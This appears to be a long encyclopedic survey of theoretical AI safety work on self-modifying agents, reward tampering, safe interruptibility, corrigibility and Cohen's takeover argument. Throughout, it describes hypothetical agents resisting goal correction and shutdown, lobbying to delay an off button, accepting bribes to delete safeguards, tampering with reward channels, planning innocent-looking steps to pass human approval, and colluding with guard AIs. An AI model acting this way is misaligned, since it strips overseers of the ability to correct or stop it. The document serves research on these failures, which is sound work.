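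The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. An agent that acts many times could maximise expected utility under its current beliefs about u, but those beliefs would change as more rewards arrived. Its goals would then change too, which would give it a reason to avoid learning or even to remove its ability to learn. The restricted agent's value formula is meant to avoid this by using the agent's future beliefs, but Everitt and Hutter left the extension to longer sequences of actions for future work.

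## Agents that can change their own goals or policy

An agent that can rewrite its own goal must judge the rewrite by either its current goal or the new one. Omohundro assumed it would use the current one when he argued that a chess robot would resist reprogramming. In a 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent preserves its goal if it judges the future by its current goal and foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour. They think designers who overlook self-modification are likely to leave out one of these conditions.

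### Two kinds of self-modification

The model splits each action into two parts. One part acts on the world, as a chess move does, and the other can modify the agent. In the policy version, the second part picks the policy that will choose the next action. In the utility version, it picks the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. An agent that always keeps its current policy or utility function behaves like a standard agent.

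Strictly speaking, the agent picks a name for its next policy, such as the text of a program. A policy's output includes the next policy, so if every policy could appear in an output, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent can't adopt them.

These definitions cover both a robot that patches its own code at a terminal and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. They don't cover ordinary learning, because a Q-learning program follows the same rule from histories to actions throughout, even though its moves change with experience. Everitt and colleagues let their agents make any modification at any step, which probably no real machine could do. Their main positive result still holds for more limited agents, because an agent that chooses not to modify itself when every modification is available will also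 choose not to when only some are.

In their chess example, because of a bug, the text interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the Q-value of an action. In each, uₜ is the agent's current utility function and uₜ₊₁ is the one it will have at the next step. V is the value of everything after that, and the policy in brackets is the one the agent expects to follow later.

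- Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)], where the goal the agent has by then scores each later step
- Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)], where the current goal scores every later step
- Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)], where the current goal also scores every later step, but the agent allows for the policy it is about to install

Suppose honest chess earns 0.6 per step. After the rewrite, all moves are equally good under the agent's new goal, and its play earns 0.1 per step by the original goal. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of a constant reward is ten times the reward per step. The three agents calculate the following values, counting from the first move after the decision.

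| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy expected to act | Keep the goal | Rewrite to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | current | 6 | 10 | rewrite |
| Ignorant | current | current | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | current | future | 6 | 1 | keep |

The rewrite is worth 1 by the original goal, whichever agent makes it. The hedonistic agent ignores this loss because its new goal will not count it as a loss. The ignorant agent would care about the loss but doesn't foresee it, because it assumes it will keep playing honest chess however it changes its own program.

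### The three theorems

By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent has an optimal policy that always installs the "always 1" goal. This policy is optimal because it achieves a value of 1/(1−γ), the maximum for any policy. This holds whether or not the agent foresees its later behaviour, because the new goal gives all behaviour the same score. The agent might then resist shutdown and changes to its new goal, or it might be indifferent to shutdown. Everitt and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for each outcome.

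An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that are identical except for one self-modification (Theorem 15). It calculates value as if its current policy will choose every later action, and neither the percepts it predicts nor its utilities depend on the modification. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore damage its own computer at any step, much as AIXI might drop an anvil on itself.

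By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original goal. To see why, suppose the agent could install a successor policy that would choose a worse action after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of installing the successor. Keeping the original policy would avoid the loss and change nothing else, so an optimal agent won't install the flawed successor. The same argument then applies to the successor it does install, and to each one after that.

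Bill Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that ignorant agents also have such a policy, along with other optimal policies that are disastrous. Theorem 16 applies to every optimal policy, so it holds whichever one the agent chooses. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are harmless as judged by its original goal.

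The guarantee covers only histories that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain nonsense for situations that never arise. It also protects only the goal. A realistic chess agent won't change its goal, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins, as an agent with a delusion box would.

### Worlds that respond to the rewrite

The proofs of Theorems 15 and 16 assume that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. The world must therefore respond in the same way to two programs that make the same moves, whatever their goals.

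An opponent that can read the agent's code might break this assumption. Suppose the opponent deliberately loses more games to any program with a particular new goal, so that an agent that adopts this goal gets 0.8 per step, as measured by its original goal. Adopting the new goal is then worth 8 and refusing is worth 6, so the realistic agent rewrites itself. It reasons as before, but replacing its original goal is now the best way to achieve that goal. Omohundro's exceptions for threats and bargains work in the same way.

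Designers could instead penalise self-modification in the utility function. Everitt and colleagues prefer to avoid this because some modifications are useful, and it might be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those.

The agent also has to know what each modification does. Suppose an unfamiliar command either improves its search, which raises its play to 0.65, or installs the "always 1" goal. If the agent assigns probability q to the second outcome, entering the command is worth 6.5 − 5.5q. This is more than 6 when q is below 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that correctly puts q at 5% will enter such commands and lose its goal one time in twenty. Everitt and colleagues hoped that later work would replace the assumption of known consequences with a general ability to learn them.

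Theorem 16 further assumes perfect optimisation. An agent that plans imperfectly may mistake a flawed successor for an improvement.

### Discounting and changes of plan

Everitt and colleagues use geometric discounting, with the same factor γ at every step. Other discounting rules can give even a realistic agent a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose an agent divides each reward by 1 plus its delay. At step 0, it learns that it can have 5 at step 5 or 8 at step 6. It values these at 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and 8/7 ≈ 1.14, so it plans to wait for the 8. At step 5, the 5 is worth 5/1 = 5 and the 8 is worth 8/2 = 4, so it takes the 5, even though it has learned nothing new since step 0.

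A realistic agent foresees this at step 0. The change of plan will lose it 0.31 by its present weights, so it would give up as much as that in immediate reward to stop its later self from taking the 5. It could do this by locking the smaller reward away or rewriting its discount rule. The proof of Theorem 16 fails because the unmodified agent is no longer the best successor. An ignorant agent would plan to wait but do nothing to bind itself, and would then take the 5.

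This reversal can't happen under geometric discounting. At γ = 0.9, waiting one more step for the 8 is worth 7.2, which is more than the immediate 5, and the agent also prefers the 8 at every earlier step. At γ = 0.6, the agent takes the 5, but it planned to do so from the start.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter developed a general theory of discounting rules in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) explains that they call a policy time-consistent if it agrees with the agent's earlier plans. Geometric discounting always produces time-consistent policies. Hyperbolic discounting, which includes the 1/(1+delay) rule, does not, and is a common model of irrational human behaviour. Power discounting, which gives step t a weight of t^(−β) with β greater than 1, is also consistent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes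 the general form, in which each step has a fixed, non-negative weight and the weights have a finite sum. Because a step's weight doesn't depend on how far away the step is, the agent never changes how much it values reward at one step relative to another.

Time consistency removes this reason for self-modification, but how much the agent values survival can still change. Under power discounting, the agent's effective horizon grows as it gets older. With β = 2 and a reward of 1 per step, it would give up to about 9.5 units of reward to prevent a permanent shutdown at step 10, and up to about 99.5 at step 100.

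### Deleting exploration and resisting correction

Many learning programs sometimes try an action that looks inferior, in case their estimate of its value is wrong. They often do this by choosing at random on a small fraction of steps. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may delete such a routine, because the routine lowers the agent's expected utility under its current beliefs.

Suppose a routine makes the chess agent play a random move one step in twenty, and the agent expects such a move to earn 0.2 instead of 0.6. The agent then values its future at 5.8 with the routine and 6 without it. The designers added the routine in case the agent's beliefs were wrong, but the agent uses those same beliefs to decide whether to keep it.

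The agent will still run experiments that it expects to gain more reward than they lose. Suppose one trial of an odd opening loses 0.4 reward and shows whether that opening would raise the reward at each later step from 0.6 to 0.9. A success would add 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 over the following steps, so the trial is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the probability of success is above 0.4/2.7, or about 15%. An agent that starts at 5% doesn't try the opening, even if the opening is excellent. Random exploration would eventually have exposed the mistake. Everitt and colleagues have the same worry about Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

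A realistic agent resists correction for a similar reason. If the designers discover that they gave it the wrong goal, the agent judges the replacement by that wrong goal. If a correction would reduce its results from 0.6 to 0.1 per step, the agent sees a total loss of 5 and has reason to accept any smaller loss to prevent it. Theorem 16 is therefore reassuring only if the original goal is what the designers wanted, which Everitt and colleagues assume when they measure their agents' performance.

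### Tampering with the reward function

Most reinforcement learning agents receive rewards from a program rather than carrying a fixed utility function. Someone can update that program, and the agent may be able to alter it too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies the incentives with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it optimises and circles everything else. Arrows into circles and diamonds show causal influence, while arrows into squares show what the agent knows when it decides.

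An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that variable, to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has this goal, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

The example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent that maximises the rewards it receives does best by making both objects worth 1 and then collecting all of them. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to its later reward.

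Everitt and colleagues remove this path with what they call current-RF (reward function) optimisation, a method Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for self-rewriting programs. At each step, the agent predicts the states its plans would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. It gains nothing directly by changing its future reward function, because that function does not score the current plan.

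It may still gain indirectly, because the later function will guide its later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs by how they treat this effect, which can make the agent's behaviour inconsistent over time:

- A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes the effect into account. It avoids the user and the tiles, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks.
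- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor changes the tiles, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

The TI-considering agent is the same as the realistic agent. The TI-ignoring agent reasons like the ignorant agent, which doesn't account for changes to itself. This looked like a defect in the chess example, but it is useful when the user wants to correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

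*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) reports an experiment with a similar grid, where the agent could push a word that determined which objects earned reward. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. The standard agent learned to push the word and collect rocks. It received more reward than a current-RF agent, which left the word alone and did much better at collecting diamonds. The current-RF agent learned separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and the current position of the word determined which it used. It would therefore have switched to rocks if it had pushed the word by accident. The agent must also be able to look up what the current reward function would give in any situation, which standard agents can't do.

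The 2021 analysis divides the earlier assumption about modifications into three: the reward function does not directly affect the world, it carries no information about what will happen there, and its rewards do not depend on what the function will later be. Each of these can fail in practice. For example, if other agents can inspect the reward function, an agent may change its own function to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may make the change to observe that reaction.

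### Goals that the agent can learn but not steer

TI-ignoring agents accept corrections but don't plan for them. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that let an agent plan for corrections without trying to influence what it will be told to want.

A direct learning agent treats the user's instructions as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function, as the robot in the off-switch game does. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds. Its only incentive regarding the instructions is to make them more informative. This incentive could still lead to harm, because an agent could get information by interrogating the user forcibly. The designers also have to specify how instructions relate to what the user really wants, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn this relation from its data.

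A counterfactual agent uses the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. In the grid, it predicts that the user would have corrected the function, so it collects diamonds. The agent can't change what would have happened under that policy, so it can't steer its own goal. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that either kind of agent could also be TI-ignoring about the learning process itself, so that the user could switch that process off if it went wrong.

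All these agents might still tamper with the information that reaches the reward function. A self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver might find a way to appear to be at its destination and stop driving. Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations, so that a car that knows its GPS is wrong gets no reward for the false position. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, and training can change how the agent encodes them. For example, a pair of numbers such as (0.9, 0.1) might come to mean the opposite. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist updates to its model of the world as well as to its goal, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to.

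### Interruptions

Human supervisors often need to override an agent without changing its goal. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person has to shut down the robot and carry it indoors. These interruptions lower the average reward for working outside to 0.5, if we ignore the time the robot takes to go out. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, even though its designers wanted it to work outside.

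Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after enough learning, it behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats this property as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their creators correct mistakes.

A small example shows how maximising the reward actually received can lead an agent to avoid interruption. In the first of two states, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can keep earning 1 per step unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions happen at least half the time. An agent that takes such interruptions into account therefore never enters the state where people can interrupt it.

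Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions then depends on how it updates its estimates. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, two standard algorithms move their estimate for the previous action towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best next action
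- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), using the next action it actually takes

If a supervisor forces a poor next action, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the action that led there, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also showed how to make an ideal, uncomputable agent safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments. If designers modelled the shutdown as part of the environment, Q-learning would learn to avoid it like any other low reward.

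The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to keep exploring, and constant interruptions in one situation could prevent that. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let button presses sometimes fail, with a probability that shrinks over time. One schedule that meets their conditions has a failure rate of c/log t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about one press in seven fails at step 1,000 and one in fourteen at step 1,000,000. A designer can choose a much smaller c, but the agent then explores less in the places where people interrupt it. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it covers pauses and temporary overrides but not permanent shutdown.

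### When something else changes the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any process that changes an agent's action after its policy selects it and before it is executed. The change may come from a supervisor, a safety filter, a worn-out motor or the random moves of an exploration routine. They add a function to the standard model that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy.

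An agent might avoid unwelcome modifications in two ways. It could steer towards states where the modifications would restrict it less, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch beforehand. It could also shape its policy to avoid triggering modifications, for example by making its internal workings look harmless to a supervisor who inspects them.

Which of these incentives arises depends on the equation that the learning algorithm solves. Algorithms that try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn most, such as evolution strategies, can have both. Q-learning instead solves the Bellman optimality equation,

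Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

The Bellman optimality equation, which Q-learning solves, does not include the function that modifies actions. Langlois and Everitt proved that the equation's solution is therefore the optimal policy for a world without modifications, even when the agent trains in a world that has them. In the two-state example, Q-learning keeps choosing to move, however often people interrupt it.

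Sarsa's response to action modification depends on how it is implemented. An ordinary decision process has only one next action, but when actions can be modified, the programmer has to decide whether Sarsa learns from the action that the policy chose or the one that the agent's body carried out. With the first, Sarsa ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. With the second, it has an incentive to avoid states where modifications reduce its reward, and its equations may have no solution. The two versions show that an algorithm's response to modification cannot be predicted from whether it learns from its own policy (as Sarsa does) or can learn about a different one (as Q-learning can), although researchers had suspected that it could.

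Langlois and Everitt tested their agents in one environment with an off switch and in another with whisky, which gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions more random. The agents that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the ones that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. These algorithms do not distinguish a supervisor's override from the random actions caused by whisky, so an agent that ignores one also ignores the other. A designer who wants an agent to accept overrides but avoid damage has to build in the distinction, for instance by modelling the damage as part of the environment.

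### Simulations of a car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman simulated an agent that resembles the realistic one. It has an exact model of its small world and evaluates the future with its current reward function. It runs a car factory for 25 steps with γ = 0.9. Each petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars are always worth 1. The agent can make ten cars per step, or make nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a later or earlier press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after step 6.

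To lobby, the agent gives up one petrol car, or 2 units of reward. Each step of delay lets it make ten petrol cars instead of ten electric ones, for a gain of 10 units before discounting. In the simulations, the agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect. If one step of lobbying delays the button press by 1.5 steps or more, people never press the button in the factory's lifetime.

Raising the value of electric cars after the button press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. Holtman's solution uses a version of the compensating reward from indifference methods, and the agent calculates this reward when the button is pressed. It equals what the agent would have earned under the old reward function minus what it expects to earn under the new one. At every level of lobbying power shown, the agent with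 this correction made petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric.

Holtman argues that indifferent agents seemed to have no reason to preserve their shutdown behaviour partly because Soares and colleagues' model places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, and his agent protects it, but only from changes that could affect its behaviour. Before the shutdown button was pressed, the agent had no preference about whether the value of an electric car changed from 1 to 1.5, because it would go on making petrol cars either way. It refused a change to 2, which might have led it to make electric cars instead. The change to 1.5 is the kind of harmless modification that Theorem 16 allows.

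Holtman also tested whether the agent would rewrite its reward function in exchange for a reward. A character called the Bribal Cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted its correction. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then began to lobby against the button. Holtman next added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. Since 5,000 cars are worth 10,000, the agent now refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

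A penalty that large creates other problems. The agent may devote many resources to protecting its reward function from very unlikely events such as meteorite strikes. It also becomes easy to blackmail. If someone threatens to alter the function unless the agent hands over two petrol cars, which are worth 4, it should comply even if it thinks the threat has only a 0.04% chance of being real.

The correction doesn't cancel other reasons the agent may have to interfere with the button. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced car production in that step by 1%, but pressed it at once or permanently disabled it when interfering increased production by 1%. Holtman concludes that designers must build the machine so that interfering with the button always uses up resources. He expects this to be fairly easy, but it makes the agent's good behaviour depend on the button's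 physical construction as well as on the agent's reward function.

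## The argument that cheap experiments lead an agent to control its reward

Ring and Orseau's reward agent uses a delusion box once it is confident that the box exists, but they don't explain how it becomes confident. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne offer an explanation in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their idealised agent has to work out from its observations what its rewards depend on. At least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen, and it can tell them apart with a small experiment. The result favours the hypothesis under which the agent does best by taking control of its reward signal. Cohen and Hutter wrote for general readers in The Conversation (*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*) that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

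### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always accurate, so no failure in the example can come from a flawed measure. People want an AI agent to raise the number, so they point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits in the image and gives the agent the result as its reward. Nobody can write down a complete model of the real world, as programmers can for chess, so the agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

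In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why designers can't simply tell the agent to make the world better. An agent needs a rule for choosing actions, and he has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into such a rule, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Language models now act on written instructions, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, so the question of what those rewards depend on still arises.

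The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- Distal hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- Proximal hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" here means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means close to it. Another possible proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the reading program. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, all these numbers are the same. Every past reward therefore fits the distal and proximal hypotheses equally well, and more experience of the same kind can't distinguish them.

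The agent can test the distal hypothesis against the proximal one by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The camera sees the paper, so the reward is 1. Suppose the agent initially gave the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 1% and thought that, under the distal hypothesis, a fault would produce a reward of 1 in one test out of a hundred. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the proximal hypothesis rises to about 50% after one test and 99% after two.

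The test was almost certain to come out this way, because all rewards reach the agent through the channel. When the box and the camera disagree, the reward matches the camera's reading, so an experiment can refute the distal hypothesis but not the proximal one. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from what it refers to. If we send a large reward because something in the world pleases us, the agent may infer that sending the reward was what pleased us, and nothing it observes can contradict this.

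For the same reason, Cohen told Hear This Idea that he dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful designer could have specified the reward correctly. The magic box already measures exactly what people want, but the agent can still intervene because some physical device has to deliver the measurement.

### The six assumptions

The argument has six numbered assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" means existential risk). The third assumption involves inductive bias, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before seeing any evidence.

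| | Assumption | Step that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about the dynamics of its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. | The agent thinks of both hypotheses. |
| 2 | An advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. | It compares the value of a test with its cost. |
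| 3 | An advanced agent probably lacks a large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one. | It gives the proximal hypothesis enough weight to be worth testing. |
| 4 | Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are possible, and their cost is small according to both. | It runs the test and adopts the proximal hypothesis. |
| 5 | If we can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. | Some plan gives the agent lasting control of its reward. |
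| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. | People try to stop the plan and fail. |

In support of Assumption 1, Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at thinking of possible causes. This shows that the agent needs hypotheses about the patient, but not that it needs any about its reward. Their other example is more relevant because an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to use its early attempts at each game to find out what earns points. An agent with only one task might never need to find out what determines its reward. Critics also doubt that training produces agents that care about reward at all.

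Assumption 4 mentions both hypotheses because the agent doesn't yet know which is true, so it has to consider how much reward the experiment would lose under each. Holding up a sheet of paper for a second loses very little under either. Cohen points out in an essay that the relevant loss is that of the least costly way to do the experiment. Anyone who claims that an extremely capable agent has no way to do it at a small loss therefore has to give an argument for the particular setting. This argument is persuasive for the sheet of paper, but less so for tests that are slow, risky or irreversible.

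### When the test is worth running

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work and could earn 1 per step if it controlled what the camera saw. A test takes one step and loses 0.1 of reward. Let w be the probability that the agent gives the proximal hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the test leads to a gain of 0.4 at every later step, so testing is worthwhile when

w × 0.4γ/(1−γ) > 0.1

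| γ | Smallest w at which the agent tests |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% |
| 0.999 | 0.025% |

A far-sighted agent will therefore test a hypothesis that it considers very unlikely. Cohen argued this in a forum discussion about whether an AI system would more naturally learn the goal its supervisor intended or an unintended one. He said that even if the agent finds the intended goal quite a bit more plausible, it is worth trying the other one "just in case" when the agent has a long horizon and the test sacrifices little reward. He gave Hear This Idea a contrasting example, in which one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1, testing the less likely hypothesis could raise the agent's expected total reward by at most about five billionths.

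The calculation assumes that the agent can control its reward without effort once it has run the test. Lasting control may be harder to get than holding up a sheet of paper, and the argument relies on Assumptions 5 and 6 to claim that the agent can get it.

### Why a sheet of paper is not enough

An agent that accepts the proximal hypothesis expects the most reward if the camera sees a 1 at every later step. It could leave the paper where it is, but people would soon notice that it had stopped doing its job and would switch it off. Cohen argues that an agent with a long horizon would foresee this and choose a plan that prevents anyone from interfering, which in his view means taking over the world.

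Self-preservation enters the argument here because the reward is already as high as it can be, so the agent can improve its prospects only by making the supply more secure. When an interviewer from Hear This Idea suggested that the agent might seal itself in with its sheets of paper, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. The agent will raise its probability of a million years of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ if it can. With one unit of reward per second, that improvement adds about 28 million units of expected reward without discounting, but at most 0.0009 with a discount factor of γ = 0.999.

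Even 0.0009 may be enough. Cohen doesn't see how a designer would make an agent that only maximises reward treat energy use as a drawback, as people do. Gallow's objection, that resources may not be worth what an agent gives up to get them, is weaker here than for the agent delivering milk, because an agent with a full reward has no errand to delay. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for resources such as energy, in which the agent leaves people none for growing food.

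But a precaution is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds. Cohen accepts a version of this when he says that once the agent is almost certain of its reward, unprecedented actions such as taking its own computer apart look less attractive, because something might go wrong. Large engineering projects can go wrong too, so the agent would presumably stop when the next precaution would add as much risk as it removed. People might be unable to live with what the agent had done by then, but the argument doesn't establish where it would stop.

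The interviewers also asked why the agent wouldn't do something easier, such as rewriting the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that the agent would still expect people to shut the computer down the next day. Rewriting the cell could be optimal only as part of a plan that also kept people away from the computer. The agent also wouldn't edit its own program to delete the proximal hypothesis and become what its designers wanted, because by its current beliefs that might mean giving up most of the reward it could get.

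An agent may protect its plan without protecting itself. Cohen's essay considers an agent that makes all its predictions on the condition that nobody will press its off switch, much as the indifference methods intend. This agent has no reason to protect itself from the switch, but it may still launch a helper program to secure the reward channel. It would have reason to make the helper work without further input, since it can foresee other ways it might fail, such as a bombing. Switching off the agent would then not stop the helper, and people could face a powerful program guarding the reward channel of a computer that is no longer running.

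Cohen doubts that supervision would prevent this. If a person has to approve each action, the agent needs a plan whose steps look innocent, but it would need such a plan even without this check. Other AI systems could act as guards, but if they also maximise reward, Assumptions 1 to 4 apply to them too. The most advanced agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Designers could instead give a guard the goal of keeping the first agent's reward at 0, but Cohen thinks this would be unstable, because the first mistake by either side could decide the outcome. His argument seems strongest for guards that maximise long-term reward, and it doesn't cover other kinds of guard.

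### Could a prior favour the distal hypothesis?

An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to keep the world good. If the box is always right, this would be harmless by definition. If the reward came from a person who typed in how satisfied she was, the distal hypothesis could even discourage a takeover, because she might not like it. Most of the danger in the argument therefore comes from the weight the agent gives to the proximal hypothesis, which is the subject of Assumption 3.

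Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption fails in some settings. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a short description. The alternative has to describe Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records who won. The program would find the first description so much simpler that it would never test the second. Testing would also be hard, because the program would have to influence the people watching through its pawn moves.

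If the proximal hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe, the prior over program lengths puts the odds against it at about 10³⁰ to 1, and no realistic horizon would justify a test. But an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras and computers might need only 10 more bits, which gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of about 0.1%. According to the earlier table, that agent runs the test at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 0.99. These bit counts are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

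In his essay, Cohen argues that most economically useful agents will resemble the second one. They will work in the real world, and developers will probably start them off with ready-made world models. He discusses two apparent exceptions, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Both solve problems in a small artificial world, and people had already noticed that the solutions would be useful outside it. A very advanced agent could find such problems for itself, so Cohen expects operators to have little reason to confine it to just one. This prediction about what developers will want could turn out wrong if they come to see confinement as a safety measure.

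Cohen argues more generally that an agent that dismisses the proximal hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less capable. However, a bias against one kind of hypothesis need not extend to the rest. The memory penalty in his own boxed agent, BoMAI, is meant to create such a limited bias.

One of the Hear This Idea interviewers proposed teaching the bias through examples. During training, the designers would hold paper in front of the camera and tell the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell it through some signal, such as a button press. The agent could then believe that its reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This modified proximal hypothesis fits all the examples and is only a little longer than the old one. With enough such complications,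 designers might make the proximal hypothesis so long that the agent ignored it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

Even a very strong bias might not last, because the agent can get evidence without running an experiment. Dirt on the lens or a misread digit also makes the camera and the box disagree. If each of these accidents is 100 times more likely under the proximal hypothesis, about 15 of them cancel out a 100-bit disadvantage.

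The argument assumes that the agent treats the reward it receives as what it has to explain. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent treats reward only as evidence about utility, so an odd reading need not refute anything. Its rule would also forbid the test with the sheet of paper, for the same reason it forbids the chess agent from fixing its sensor. The argument therefore does not apply to the restricted agent, but the conditions on that agent are hard to meet.

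### Must a capable agent be unsure of its goal?

Cohen accepts that an agent fully convinced of the distal hypothesis would not tamper with its reward, but he doubts that a very capable agent could be so sure. In an example he discussed on Hear This Idea, an agent trains on a video game that rewards it for reaching a star, which is always on the right. Both "reach the star" and "go right" fit its training. An agent that has settled on "go right" fails when the star appears on the left. A better agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, see what reward it got, and adjust its behaviour. Cohen expects agents to be less capable if they become certain of one hypothesis when the evidence fits another equally well.

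The example shows that certainty is harmful when it is misplaced. An agent certain that its goal was to reach the star would have done as well as the cautious one, and sooner. An agent can also be sure of its goal but unsure how to reach it, like the chess robot when it considers a new opening. Cohen's claim is therefore strongest for agents that have to learn new tasks from feedback while they work. A system that does many jobs for many people seems to be such an agent, although it could perhaps learn what each person wants while keeping a more general goal fixed.

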